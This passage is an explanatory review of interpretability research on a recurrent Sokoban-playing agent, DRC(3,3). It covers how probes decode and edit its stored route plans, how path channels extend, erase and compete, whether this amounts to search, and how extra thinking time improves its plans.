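Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent uses these forecasts by editing them in two types of level, each with a short and a long route. In the agent-route levels, all the boxes and targets are in one region, which the agent can reach by two paths. In the box-route levels, three boxes are already next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target by two routes. Each type had 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

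The edit is the one given earlier, which adds a probe's weights $w$ to the memory $g$ at a square, but with an adjustable strength $\alpha$:

$$g' = g + \alpha w$$

In the main experiment, $\alpha$ was 1. Bush and colleagues repeated the "never" edits along the short route at each step of the episode. They repeated the edit for a direction only until the agent had moved onto the first square of the long path, if the edit was made there, or had pushed the fourth box off its starting square, if the edit was made there instead. The table compares the results with those of random vectors.

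| Levels solved by the long route (%) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent routes, probe's vectors | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent routes, random vectors | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box routes, probe's vectors | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box routes, random vectors | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, probably because the levels have only two routes, so almost anything that disrupts the short one can leave the agent on the long one. Their success also varied widely between vectors, with standard deviations of over 30 percentage points for the agent routes. The evidence is therefore the gap in success between the probe's vectors and the random ones. This gap is very wide for the agent routes and for box routes at layer 3, but only about 25 points for box routes at layer 1, which is much less convincing.

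Changes elsewhere on the board give another reason to think that the edits act through the plan. The edit specified a direction at just one square, but in the examples that Bush and colleagues drew, the network filled in the rest of the long route itself, and after four steps the decoded arrows followed that route.

The edits succeeded less often when $\alpha$ was too small or too large. Leaving out the "never" edits reduced success on both types of level, but much more on the agent routes. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network uses different mechanisms to plan walking and pushing, and that planning a walk depends more on marking which squares to avoid.

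Edits could also make the agent do better, which is more impressive than making it do worse because that is fairly easy. Bush and colleagues used 200 levels of the kind described earlier, in which pushing a nearby box onto its target seals off a corridor. Without extra thinking time, the agent failed all of them. In one version, they edited only the map of the agent's steps, so that it showed the agent walking into the corridor through the target square at the entrance. At layer 2, this edit often led the agent to push the box out of the way and solve the level, although the edit did not refer to the box. Editing only the box's push direction worked no better than random vectors at layer 2, but at layer 3 it worked better than editing the steps. They infer that the network detects conflicts between planned steps and planned pushes at layer 2 or on the way to layer 3. If so, the two maps affect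 each other as well as the agent's moves.

### Harder levels and smaller edits

Handmade levels with two good routes make it easier to test for a plan. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues instead used about 3,400 levels from the hardest standard set, which Guez and colleagues had built from levels that their trained agents failed to solve. Taufeeque's team probed both the cell state and the output of all three layers, a total of 192 numbers per square. The team left out the first five steps of each episode because the plan was still forming.

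The probes predicted the direction in which a box would leave a square with an F1 score of 86.4 percent, and the direction in which the agent would leave it with a score of 72.3 percent. The box probe predicted movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 percent accuracy. Fifty steps is a large part of an episode limited to 120, so the agent's memory contains much more than its next few moves.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that they needed a different edit to change the agent's behaviour on these levels. For a probe with weights $p$, the edit is

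$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p)$$

where $h$ stands for the activations and $h \cdot p$ is the probe's current score for the desired direction. Here $\alpha$ is a target score. If the current score is lower, the edit raises it exactly to the target, and otherwise it does nothing. They also set the scores of the other answers to zero. By contrast, adding the probe's weights once always raises the score by the same amount, $\lVert p \rVert^2$. Suppose that this amount is 4, the current score is −10 and the target is 30. Adding the weights once brings the score only to −6, and reaching the target takes ten times as much. A fixed edit can therefore be too weak to overturn a firm plan.

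Editing the box directions changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3 percent of cases. Many of the failures occurred when the new direction would have pushed a box into an obvious dead end. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore also tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without causing such a dead end. This best-case figure was 82.5 percent. It is generous, but fairer than the average because it does not penalize the agent for avoiding dead ends. When the agent's own direction was edited instead, the average was 7.1 percent and the best case 20.7 percent.

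They could also read out which box came next, with an F1 of 74.2 percent, slightly higher than for the agent's direction. But editing this information changed the agent's behaviour as intended in at most 15.1 percent of cases.

### Why the two studies rank the maps differently

Bush and colleagues found that edits to the agent's path worked better than edits to a box's route. Taufeeque and colleagues found the reverse, by a wide margin. The results do not contradict each other, because the agent had to do different things in the two sets of experiments.

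Both routes in the handmade levels led to a solution, so the agent could follow the edited plan without harm, but on a hard level an arbitrary change of direction is often a mistake.

The edits also covered different amounts of the plan. Bush and colleagues blocked the short route on every square and kept it blocked throughout the episode, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the square where the box, target or agent currently was. The memory at the other squares still held the old plan, and Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that this contradiction caused some of the failures. When they stopped editing, the agent usually worked out a better plan and followed it.

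Taufeeque and colleagues gave the most specific explanation in a later paper, from 2025. They reported that the agent's stored steps affect its behaviour only when it isn't pushing a box, and that they had not restricted the test to such moments. While the agent is pushing, the map of box pushes determines its move. In the agent-route levels, the edited stretch was a walk to the boxes, where the map of the agent's steps should matter most.

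Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributes. The two groups also trained their own networks, one for 250 million steps and the other for 2 billion. Their probes for the agent's movement differed too, with one predicting how the agent would enter a square and the other how it would leave. The studies agree that the map of box pushes governs behaviour in a substantial share of cases, on both easy and hard levels.

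### Path channels

A probe combines many channels into one reading, so it shows that the plan is in the memory but not which channels hold it. Taufeeque and colleagues examined each of the 96 output channels of their DRC(3,3) and found that most had a recognisable meaning. Twenty follow the movement of boxes. For example, one becomes active at the squares from which the agent will push a box down. Ten others follow the agent's own steps, and 29 combine several directions. These 59 are the *path channels*, and one can read the plan from them by looking at where each is active.

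Of the other 37 channels, eight mark objects such as targets, eight represent the agent's next action, and 21 have no clear meaning. Erasing what the path channels had carried over from the previous step hurt the agent's play far more than doing the same to the other channels.

Taufeeque and colleagues labeled the channels by eye, but also checked the labels with a regression that predicts a channel's activity from a list of features. When the features included future movements, the correlation between predicted and actual activity averaged 66.4 percent for the box channels and 50.8 percent for the agent channels. With only the present contents of the board, the correlation was below 20 percent for every channel. Bush and colleagues made the same comparison with their baseline, in the opposite direction.

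In this network, the activity in a channel is often shifted by a square or so from the place it refers to, and different channels have different shifts, so the forecast for a square is near the matching position in the memory but not always exactly on it. This may be because the network's encoder uses 4-by-4 filters, which have no middle square. The shifts only slightly qualify the one-square probe finding, which came from a network with a different encoder.

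Taufeeque and colleagues tested the channels on 10,000 moves by changing their activity according to the labels and checking whether this could make the agent take a different action.

| What was edited | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels | 98.9 to 99.7 |
| Box and agent path channels together | 88.1 |
| Box path channels | 86.3 |
| Agent path channels | 53.2 |
| Box probe, from the 2024 study | 82.5 |
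| Agent probe, from the 2024 study | 20.7 |

The near-perfect scores for the next-action channels are the least informative about planning, because those channels lie just before the output and changing them is almost the same as changing the action. The 86.3 percent score for the box channels matters more, but it is only slightly higher than the probe's score, and the margins of error overlap. The gain for the agent's movements is much larger. Taufeeque and colleagues explain this gain by noting that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, so part of each edit was wasted.

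They also traced how the stored plan leads to a move. The box channels pass their routes to the agent channels, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind the box to push it. Four of the next-action channels then pick out the direction stored at the agent's square. The other four spread that direction across the whole board, and the output layers use it to choose the action. After the agent moves, the new view of the board cancels the part of the plan just carried out.

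These findings come from one network whose channels people labelled by hand. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore trained four more networks from different random starting weights and labelled their channels automatically. Each had 21 to 28 box channels, 6 to 8 agent channels and a few for the next action. The exact counts are uncertain because the automatic labels agreed only moderately with the manual ones in the original network (an F1 of 73.7 percent). Still, this architecture evidently develops the same type of storage repeatedly.

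### Two boxes that cross the same square

A map with one arrow per square cannot represent two pushes across the same square in different directions. If one box must move right across a square and another must later move down across it, the probes by Bush and colleagues would show only the earlier push.

The network gets around this by using *short-term* and *long-term* path channels. Short-term channels best predict movements in the next 10 steps or so, while long-term channels predict movements roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead. In the example, the short-term "right" channel is active at the shared square, and the long-term "down" channel holds the later push. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the short-term "right" channel also keeps the short-term "down" channel off by closing a gate that would let new activity into it. After the first box has passed, the "right" activity disappears, the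 gate opens, and the second push moves from the long-term "down" channel to the short-term one, where it is ready for use.

The plan is thus mainly a map. The channels that Taufeeque and colleagues could interpret record where things will move, and only roughly when. An agent could instead store a list of moves, such as up, left, left, down, with a separate place in its memory for each move. The only channels of this kind that they identified are those for the very next action. A list could still be hidden in the 21 unlabeled channels, or spread across many channels in a form that nobody has looked for.

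A map suits a network that applies the same small filters everywhere on the board. But if two boxes have routes that never cross, the arrows alone do not show which box the agent should push first. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and then returns to the first, apparently to save steps. Taufeeque and colleagues say they cannot yet explain how the network decides when to switch.

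### From a stored route to a choice between routes

DRC(3,3) has a causally represented plan, as defined earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis that it merely picks each move by applying a rule to the current position, because such an agent would have no use for a route stored 50 steps in advance.

The delivery robot also meets that definition. DRC(3,3) clearly does more than the robot, since it produces a route for a level it has never seen, but the edits don't show how. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a stored value for each plan that the agent could use to compare plans, and did not find one. They concluded with low confidence that the agent does not search. The network might still evaluate routes in some other way, such as by weakening a route that runs into a wall.

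*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, October 2026) gives an idea of how much of this can be found from the question alone. Du and Chung gave six language-model agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it forms internal plans and how they guide its behaviour. The agents could run experiments but had no access to the web. Chung is also an author of the paper by Bush and colleagues. Du and Chung divided the original findings into 11 items and counted an item only if the final report stated it and supported it with evidence. Averaged over three runs, the agents recovered 8.33 of the 11, or about 76 percent.

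The language models may have seen the 2025 paper in their training data, so this is not a clean test of discovery. But memory alone is unlikely to explain the result, because other research systems built on the same models recovered between 6 and 19 percent. A probe can find a plan only if someone has first guessed its form, and many of those systems started by probing for unsuitable things, which held back all their later work.

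The more successful agents did best at finding forecasts in the Sokoban agent's memory. They did less well at using those forecasts to redirect that agent, and at explaining how it builds and revises a plan. In particular, they missed that it seems to extend routes both forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

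## How the plan is built and corrected, and whether this is search

In a 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues examined the network's weights to find out how the agent produces the routes in its memory. The weights are the same on every board, so a mechanism found in them should be general, whereas a decoded plan shows only what happened on one board. The researchers concluded that DRC(3,3) builds routes piece by piece, starting from both ends, and weakens the ones that run into obstacles. People still disagree about whether this is search.

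### How a path grows

The network first marks a few squares near the boxes and targets. Its encoder is linear, so Taufeeque and colleagues could multiply the encoder's weights by those leading into a path channel and get a single 9-by-9 grid of weights, or *kernel*. The kernel shows which objects near a square raise or lower the channel's activity there. For a channel that represents pushing a box right, a box typically raises the activity around itself and to its right. A target raises the activity on squares to its left, because a push to the right from there would bring a box closer.

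The recurrent weights then lengthen these short paths. *Plan-extension kernels* are 3-by-3 grids of weights that carry activity from a square to its neighbours. If the "right" channel is active at a square, the forward kernel raises the channel's activity one square further right, where the box would be after the push. The backward kernel raises it one square to the left, where the box could have come from. Other kernels pass activity between channels, for example from "right" at one square to "down" at the next, which lets a path turn. The weights for turning are smaller than those for going straight, so a path usually turns only when it can't continue straight.

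Activity moves only one square per convolution, so planning is faster when paths grow from both ends. If twelve squares separate a box from a target, a path growing from the box alone needs twelve convolutions, while two paths growing towards each other need six. The network also spreads its path channels over three layers, so a path can grow by several squares in a single move. On one 20-by-20 board, paths had extended 7 to 10 squares from both the box and the target within the first four moves. The channels for the agent's own steps have similar kernels, which find a path from the agent to the box.

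A path has to stop extending at walls, targets and other boxes. The encoder and the channels that mark objects stop it by adding negative values there, which cancel the activity spreading from the path.

### In what sense this is a model of the world

A transition model predicts which state follows an action. The plan-extension kernels contain part of such a model, because the "right" kernel moves activity to the square where a push to the right would put the box. The negative values represent that a box cannot be pushed into a wall. Since the network applies the same weights at every square, it can use this partial model on boards it was not trained on.

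The model is incomplete, however, because it predicts where one box will go but not what the whole board will look like. The kernels that Taufeeque and colleagues describe also leave out the agent's need for room to stand behind a box to push it. The network must account for this somewhere, because Bush and colleagues show several levels in which the network drops a route from the decoded plan where the agent could not have got behind the box.

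### How a bad path disappears

The kernels that extend a path can also erase it. The output gate in this network ranges from −1 to 1, rather than from 0 to 1 as in a standard LSTM, so a channel's activity can be negative. The gate is strongly negative on wall squares, so a path that extends into a wall produces a negative value there. The extension kernels carry that value back along the path as they would a positive one. This weakens the last few steps, and another route can take over.

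Taufeeque and colleagues traced this on a 20-by-20 board. A path growing backward from the target reached a junction and continued straight up, because the network extends paths more strongly straight ahead than around a turn. The path hit a wall, turned right and hit a second wall. Negative activity then travelled back towards the junction and weakened the upward branch. The other branch grew instead and met the path coming from the box. When they forced the values at the second wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall.

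They also tested this on 512 levels, looking for moments when a planned square lost more than half its activity in one step and a neighbouring square had just been negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the loss in 85.1 percent of cases in the long-term path channels and 48.9 percent in the short-term ones. The second figure is lower partly because negative values in short-term channels also have other effects, such as suppressing rival paths. Because the researchers selected moments when a path was already fading next to a negative value, the percentages measure how often that value was responsible, not how often the network corrects a bad plan.

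When several routes for a box remain, the short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another at each square and strengthen themselves, so a small lead grows until only one direction is active. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a *winner-takes-all* mechanism. They built a level with two equally good routes, down then right or right then down. Both were active at first, but within two moves one had suppressed the other. After the researchers removed the weights connecting the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. The long-term channels do not take part in this competition, so a box's planned push across a square does not erase a different push planned for later.

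### A worked example

Consider a 3-by-3 patch of a Sokoban board:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | box | floor | wall |
| **b** | floor | wall | target |
| **c** | floor | floor | floor |

The agent can walk around the outside of the patch to get behind the box whenever it needs to, but we will keep the box inside the patch. The direct route to the target would be right, right, down, but a wall at a3 blocks it. The detour is down, down, right, right, up. If the agent pushes the box right even once, it loses the level, because the walls at a3 and b2 leave the box stuck at a2.

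The numbers below are illustrative. They come from a much simpler rule than the network's, and nobody measured them. In each pass, every planned push on a route keeps its old value $x$ and changes as follows:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{neighbours in a straight line}) + \tfrac{1}{4}\,(\text{neighbours round a turn}) - \tfrac{1}{4}\,(\text{rival})$$

A push's neighbours are the pushes just before and after it on the same route. Only "right" and "down" at the box's own square are rivals, and a rival counts only while its value is positive. Once a path enters the wall, the value at that point becomes −100 permanently. All values are rounded to whole numbers, with halves going up, and none can fall below −100.

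The input kernels give "right" at the box a value of 20 and "down" a value of 16, so the direct route starts with the higher value. They also give "up" a value of 20 at c3, the square below the target.

| Pass | Right at a1 | Right at a2 | Right at a3 (wall) | Down at a1 | Down at b1 | Right at c1 | Right at c2 | Up at c3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
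| 1 | 16 | 10 | 0 | 11 | 8 | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 | −100 | 11 | 14 | 5 | 10 | 21 |
| 3 | 24 | −23 | −100 | 14 | 21 | 14 | 18 | 24 |
| 4 | 9 | −61 | −100 | 19 | 32 | 28 | 31 | 29 |
| 5 | −26 | −100 | −100 | 33 | 49 | 52 | 52 | 37 |

In pass 2, the direct path reaches the wall, and the two halves of the detour meet at c1. In pass 3, the wall's value changes the value of "right" at a2 to $18 + \tfrac{1}{2}(18) - \tfrac{1}{2}(100) = -23$. This change has not yet reached the box, and the value of "right" at a1 is still rising. In pass 4, the value of "right" at a1 falls to 9, and "down" now has a higher value. After pass 5, only the detour remains.

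An agent that had to move after pass 3 would push the box right and lose. The wall is only two squares from the box, but the agent still needs more than three passes to correct its plan.

### How far the tests support this account

The kernels in the real network are less tidy than this. The clearest pictures of plan extension are averages of many kernels. Taufeeque and colleagues report that many individual kernels have the ideal pattern, but that most have a shifted version of it or one with an extra square or two. They found similar averages in their four other networks, most of which also had the pattern of competition between directions, so the mechanism is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But the detailed demonstrations of erasing and competition come from a few boards and one network.

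The account also explains why the agent usually prefers short routes. A shorter path tends to win because its two ends meet sooner, after which it suppresses the others. The strength of a path does not measure its length. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partial paths in its memory, one 13 squares long in total and the other 7. When both paths were two squares short of the target, the network chose the longer one. When the longer path was three squares short and the shorter path was two squares short, the network chose the shorter one.

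A further test used much larger boards than the 10-by-10 ones the agent had trained on. The agent's final layers accept only 10-by-10 boards, so the researchers replaced them with a small probe that reads the next action. The network could then solve the 20-by-20 board described above, but not 30-by-30 or 40-by-40 versions of it. On the 40-by-40 board, the path faded after 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying the kernels that update the hidden state made the path last longer, and the agent then solved that board.

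The paper's main text gives the scaling factor as 1.4, but in its appendix the agent succeeds at 1.2 and its plan gets stuck in a loop at 1.4. According to the appendix, the scaling applied to all the kernels connecting hidden states, and scaling only the path channels' kernels worked less well. The test therefore supports the idea that the agent fails on large boards because its paths fade, but it does not show that the plan-extension kernels specifically are the cause.

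A simple calculation suggests why the useful range is narrow. Suppose that each square passes on 85 percent of its activity to the next. After 15 squares, about 9 percent is left. Multiplying by 1.2 raises the 85 percent to 102 percent, and the activity stays nearly constant. Multiplying by 1.4 raises it to 119 percent, and after 15 squares the activity is almost 14 times as strong. Negative values would then have trouble erasing a wrong path. (The real network's gates limit such growth, so this is only a rough guide.)

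Taufeeque and colleagues also examined when the competition between directions appeared during training. They used the average weight connecting a direction's channels to themselves, $w_{\text{self}}$, and the average weight connecting them to the channels of other directions, $w_{\text{cross}}$:

$$\frac{w_{\text{self}} - w_{\text{cross}}}{|w_{\text{self}}| + |w_{\text{cross}}|}$$

This measure rose from about −1 to +1 between 10 million and 19 million steps, within the first hundredth of training. It equals +1 whenever the first weight is positive and the second negative, however small they are, so weights of 0.01 and −0.01 give the same result as the final values of about 0.5 and −0.2. The jump therefore shows that the weights took on these signs early, but it doesn't establish that the network began to choose between plans at that point. The competition continued to strengthen for the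 rest of training.

### The case that the agent searches

Bush and colleagues came to a similar view by tracking how decoded plans changed from tick to tick. They say the process resembles a parallel search in two directions that evaluates the routes it finds. In one level, the agent's first plan was to push a box down a corridor to the nearest target. The box would have blocked the corridor, leaving the agent unable to push it any further or reach another box. A few ticks later, the plan had changed to a longer route that avoided the corridor.

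Other plans changed because two boxes were heading for the same target. In one case, the upper box could reach only that target, while the lower box had alternatives. After three ticks both boxes' routes still led there, but by the fifth tick the lower box's route led to a different target. Putting one box on a target affects what the agent can do with the other, so this correction involves more than noticing a wall.

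Bush and colleagues also changed the board during play. When they added a wall across a planned route, the network found another route. When they removed a wall to open a better route, the network sometimes switched to it and sometimes kept the old plan. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching. Competition between paths would explain this well, since a complete route suppresses any new one that starts at the same box.

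The network even connected boxes to targets on boards that did not contain the agent, although it later lost some of these plans. A general procedure for finding routes would explain this better than a rule for choosing the agent's next step.

These are qualitative examples, mostly five of each kind, from levels that Bush and colleagues designed to make the plans easy to see. They show that such corrections occur, but not how often or why. The later work on the weights partly explains why by showing how an obstacle several pushes away can weaken the first push.

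### The case against

In 2024, before analysing the network's weights, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that it was not doing search. They saw its plan change over time but found no sign that it held several plans at once and chose between them. Two specific tests also gave negative results.

Taufeeque and colleagues looked for separate values for different plans by training probes to predict the network's own value estimate. A probe that read a layer's whole memory explained 97.7 to 99.7 percent of the variance in this estimate. Probes that read one square at a time explained 41.0 to 79.2 percent, and their readings showed no visible pattern of separate values for different plans. A probe that read only the average over the board did nearly as well as the whole-memory probe. The researchers think this probe was probably counting the squares on the agent's planned path, a number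 that almost determines the value.

This is weak evidence against search. The probes learned to predict the value of the agent's situation, not the value of a route it might reject. A network could compare routes by some other quantity that these probes would not detect.

The other test compared the network with A*, a standard search algorithm. A* repeatedly examines the position with the lowest total of moves taken so far and estimated moves remaining. Here, the estimate was based on the distance between each box and its nearest target. If DRC(3,3) worked similarly, it should have needed more thinking steps on levels where A* examined more positions. The main text reports no correlation, but a figure caption mentions a weak one towards the end of the range.

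A network that extends many paths at once need not behave like A*, which examines positions one at a time. With twenty dead ends, each five squares long, an algorithm that visits one square at a time might have to visit a hundred squares, but a network that extends all the paths together could fill them in five passes. The missing correlation is therefore evidence against an A*-like search, but only weak evidence against a parallel one. Taufeeque and colleagues allow that the network might search with a different heuristic.

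A simpler explanation for their failure to find simultaneous plans is also that their probe gave only one answer per square, so it could not show that the agent was still considering both "right" and "down" for a box. The path channels can show this, and in the level with two equally good routes, the channels for both were active at first.

By 2026, when Taufeeque and colleagues published their work on path channels at the International Conference on Learning Representations, they were describing the mechanism as two-directional search. Adrià Garriga-Alonso is an author of all three papers, so the disagreement is not really between two separate groups of researchers. Most of the evidence that this is not search predates the discovery of the path channels, and the later findings weaken it considerably.

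### Whether erasing and competition count as evaluation

Erasing a path is a simple kind of evaluation. In the worked example, "right" at the box loses strength because a path that starts with that push ends at a wall. The path first grows through the intermediate square to the wall, and the negative value then travels back along it from the last push to the first. Each step may be only a local rule, such as "weaken a mark next to a negative one", but any search program also consists of simple steps. Unlike a heuristic, this chain of steps follows the consequences of the push, and the result affects whether the agent makes that push.

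This meets Bush and colleagues' requirement that an agent evaluate its plans, but it shows only whether a route is possible, not how good it is.

Competition between routes determines which one is chosen, but a route's strength is a poor measure of how good it is. The network's weights slightly favour "down" over "right", which breaks some ties. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle can also change the chosen plan for no good reason. In the experiment with two partial paths, the network chose a 13-square route over a 7-square one, although every extra step reduces the reward.

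A search algorithm doesn't always need to calculate how good each route is. *Breadth-first search* explores all routes one step at a time and stops when the first one reaches the goal. If every step is the same length, this route is the shortest, so the algorithm can choose by order of arrival instead of comparing routes. DRC(3,3) does something similar but less reliably, because straight paths strengthen faster than winding ones and established paths suppress newer ones.

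The 2024 definition of search requires the agent to select the plan with the highest value. Taufeeque and colleagues add that the evaluation may use heuristics or a partial model, and that the key feature is explicitly representing competing plans and selecting among them. The path channels do this for the routes of a single box. But if "highest value" means the highest predicted reward, the network does not meet the definition, because path strength does not track reward closely enough. The network is best described as searching for a workable route, and usually finding a short one, without calculating what each route is worth.

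Taufeeque and colleagues go further in the 2025 paper, comparing path activity to a value function because targets send positive activity along a path and obstacles send negative activity. They also claim that the network is a mesa-optimiser, Hubinger and colleagues' term for an optimiser that arises inside a trained system. This claim is less secure than the description of the mechanism. Hubinger and colleagues require an explicitly represented objective, and it is debatable whether positive values around targets are one. These values could equally be part of a procedure for connecting boxes to targets, with no separate representation of what makes a plan good.

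The analysis of the kernels also explains much less about whole levels than about single routes. A Sokoban solution has to assign four boxes to four targets and put the pushes in a workable order. Bush and colleagues' examples show the network changing an assignment, but the published analysis of the weights does not explain how it does this. The network can also fail badly at assignment. On one training level, Taufeeque and colleagues saw the agent put a box on a target, remove it, put a second box there, and repeat this indefinitely, while another target needed one of the two boxes. They compare this to Sussman's anomaly, a classic problem for planners that work on one goal at a time and undo one while achieving the next. A program that compared complete solutions should reject any plan that assigns two boxes to the same target.

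### An experiment that could decide

To separate the possibilities, researchers would need routes that differ in value but take equally long to connect. They could build levels where one box has two routes, each leading to a different target and requiring the same number of pushes and turns. Both routes would be possible, but one would prevent a second box from reaching the remaining target. Mirrored and rotated versions of each level would cancel out any preference for a particular direction.

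If the network chose the two routes about equally often, it would be making possible routes compete without comparing their outcomes. If it nearly always chose the better one, something more would have to be influencing the competition, perhaps a prediction about the second box or a rule that detects the bad layout directly.

The researchers could tell these apart by leaving the board unchanged and holding the path channels for the second box at fixed values, so that the second box's blocked route could no longer affect the choice for the first box. If the agent then chose at random, its earlier success would have depended on predicting what would happen to the second box. If it still chose correctly, it was probably using a rule. As a control, they would have to fix the same number of values elsewhere in the memory, because any disruption to the network might make the agent choose at random.

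## What more thinking time does to the plan

In the worked example, an agent that moves after three passes loses the level, while one that waits for a fourth pass pushes the box the right way. If DRC(3,3) builds its plans in a similar way, extra time before the first move should help it solve some levels it would otherwise fail. Guez and colleagues reported such a gain in 2019, years before anyone decoded a plan from the network. They used the gain as one of three pieces of evidence for their claim that the agents had learned to plan.

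### Three signs in behaviour

Guez and colleagues tested how well an agent handled unfamiliar levels, learned from little data and used extra thinking time, so that their claim would not depend on the agent's inner workings.

DRC(3,3) performed well on unfamiliar levels. After a billion training steps it solved 99 percent of new levels from the easiest set, while I2A, which uses an explicit model to simulate futures, solved 84 percent. DRC(3,3) was trained on boards with four boxes, but its success rate fell by only 3.5 percent on boards with seven. The success rate of DRC(1,1), which has one layer and runs it once per move, fell by 18.5 percent.

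To test learning from little data, Guez and colleagues trained both networks repeatedly on the same 10,000 levels, then compared their success on those levels and on new ones. The gap was 6.5 percentage points for DRC(3,3) and 33.5 for DRC(1,1).

Neither result is strong evidence of planning. In the same comparison, a ResNet, a deep network with no memory between moves, solved 96 percent of new levels, and a plain convolutional network solved 92 percent. General rules could explain much of this success, and a network whose structure matches the grid can learn such rules from fewer examples.

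A fixed rule that picks a move from the present board gains nothing from seeing the same board again, so a gain from extra time is a more specific sign of planning. Guez and colleagues made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. They tested five networks on 5,000 levels of medium difficulty, and the extra steps raised success by about 5 percent. An ordinary LSTM, without the grid-shaped memory, did not improve. The medium levels suited this test because Guez and colleagues had kept only levels that a DRC(1,1) failed ten times in a row with its memory erased at every step.

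### How much the extra time helps, and where

Taufeeque and colleagues found nearly the same gain, 4.7 percent with six thinking steps, in the network they trained. Success dropped slightly beyond sixteen steps. The agent had never had to wait that long in front of an unchanging board during training, so its plan may start to decay, as some plans did on the boards without an agent.

An explicit search can make use of much more time than a DRC can. On the hardest levels, Guez and colleagues compared a DRC(9,1) with a tree search guided by a small DRC's policy. The DRC(9,1) solved 80 percent of the levels in under 48 minutes of evaluation, and the tree search solved 94 percent in 10 hours. A tree search can keep a growing record of the positions it has tried while it tries new ones. A DRC's memory has a fixed size, and once its paths have met and suppressed the alternatives, further ticks may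 change little.

Extra time helps most on levels with long solutions. Taufeeque and colleagues found that levels where the agent needed more thinking steps before it first succeeded tended to have longer optimal solutions. They also looked at levels that the agent solved with six thinking steps but not with none. Without the extra steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, taking an easy point before its plan covered the rest of the level.

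The agent's stored plan becomes more accurate when it has extra time to think before acting. Bush and colleagues gave their agent five thinking steps, or 15 extra ticks, at the start of 1,000 episodes and decoded the plan after each tick. The decoded plan's macro F1 score rose over the 15 ticks in all three layers, for both the agent's steps and the box pushes. Taufeeque and colleagues also measured the plan's length, by following each unbroken chain of planned pushes from its box and adding up the lengths, and found that plans grew longer as well as more accurate.

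"Accurate" here means that the plan matches what the agent then does. The score would therefore rise even if the agent settled on a bad route and followed it. Only the higher success rate shows that the later plans are better.

### A corridor that must stay open

Bush and colleagues designed corridor levels that show what the agent gains from waiting. To solve one, the agent has to give up the immediate point, push the near box aside and walk through the target square at the entrance to reach the far box.

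If the agent has to move immediately, it fails all 200 levels from the editing experiment, which Bush and colleagues call Cutoff levels. It solves the vast majority of them when given thinking steps first.

A related set shows how the time needed depends on distance. Bush and colleagues built the same levels with corridors of different lengths, 80 levels for each length, and varied the number of thinking steps. The table gives the smallest number with which the agent solved at least half of the levels. (For the second row, the paper's text gives a length of 4 in one place, but the levels it describes have length 6.)

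| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed | Ticks before the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 10 | 2 | 9 |
| 14 | 3 | 12 |

A path that grew by four squares per thinking step would produce this pattern, but so would any steady rate between about three and six, because the experiment used only whole steps and four lengths.

The decoded plans show what happens in the meantime. In the examples with corridors of length 14, the plan after three ticks is to step straight towards the near box and push it onto the target, which is what the agent does if it gets no extra time. During the thinking steps, a path for the agent grows back from the far box, square by square, towards the entrance. When the path reaches the target square there, the plan for the near box changes to pushing it aside. The far end of the corridor was visible from the start, but it could not affect the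 first move until the path connected the two.

The edit to the agent's path described earlier often made the wait unnecessary. It wrote into memory the step through the target square into the corridor, which is the last piece the agent would have added to the backward path if it had had time.

These results fit the view that depth of planning is a matter of degree. The weights, the board and the rules are the same at zero thinking steps and at three, but the extra steps let more distant consequences influence the first move. It would be odd to say that the agent plans in a corridor of length 2 but not in one of length 14, when the same process runs in both and has not got far enough in the second.

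Success on any one level is still all-or-nothing, because the path either reaches the entrance before the agent moves or it doesn't. The threshold for success depends on the length of the corridor, so it is a property of the level rather than a point at which the agent becomes a planner.

### Whether any repeated computation would improve

Many computations improve with more passes, including ones unrelated to planning. A recurrent network that identifies blurry photographs might do better after ten passes than after three. DRC(3,3) also starts each level with no memory of the board, so it might need a few ticks just to encode where the walls and boxes are. If so, the gain in success from extra thinking time would not be evidence of planning.

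The ordinary LSTM didn't improve with extra passes, which shows that they don't help every recurrent network. But this is weak evidence against this objection, because that network was already much worse at Sokoban and might have lacked many things besides planning.

The decoded plans are a better answer, because they show what the extra passes change. A route grows backwards along the corridor, the time needed increases with the corridor's length, and the first move changes when the route reaches the entrance. There would be no particular reason for any of this if the network were only registering the board more clearly.

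The edits are further evidence against the objection that extra time helps by improving the network's representation of the board. Writing one future step into the network's memory adds no information about walls or boxes, yet it has much the same effect as the extra time.

This shows that the added step is enough to change the agent's behaviour, but not that thinking time works only by adding it. Researchers could test that by giving the agent its thinking steps while holding the memory at the entrance square at "never". If the agent blocked the corridor again, that would show that the gain came from the growing path. If it still solved the level, thinking time must also help in some other way. The edit would need a random-vector control, as in the other experiments.

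The corridor levels are handmade, and their solution depends on one square. On ordinary levels, though, several things could improve at once during the wait, and nobody has measured how much of the 4.7 percent comes from longer paths.

### Walking in circles

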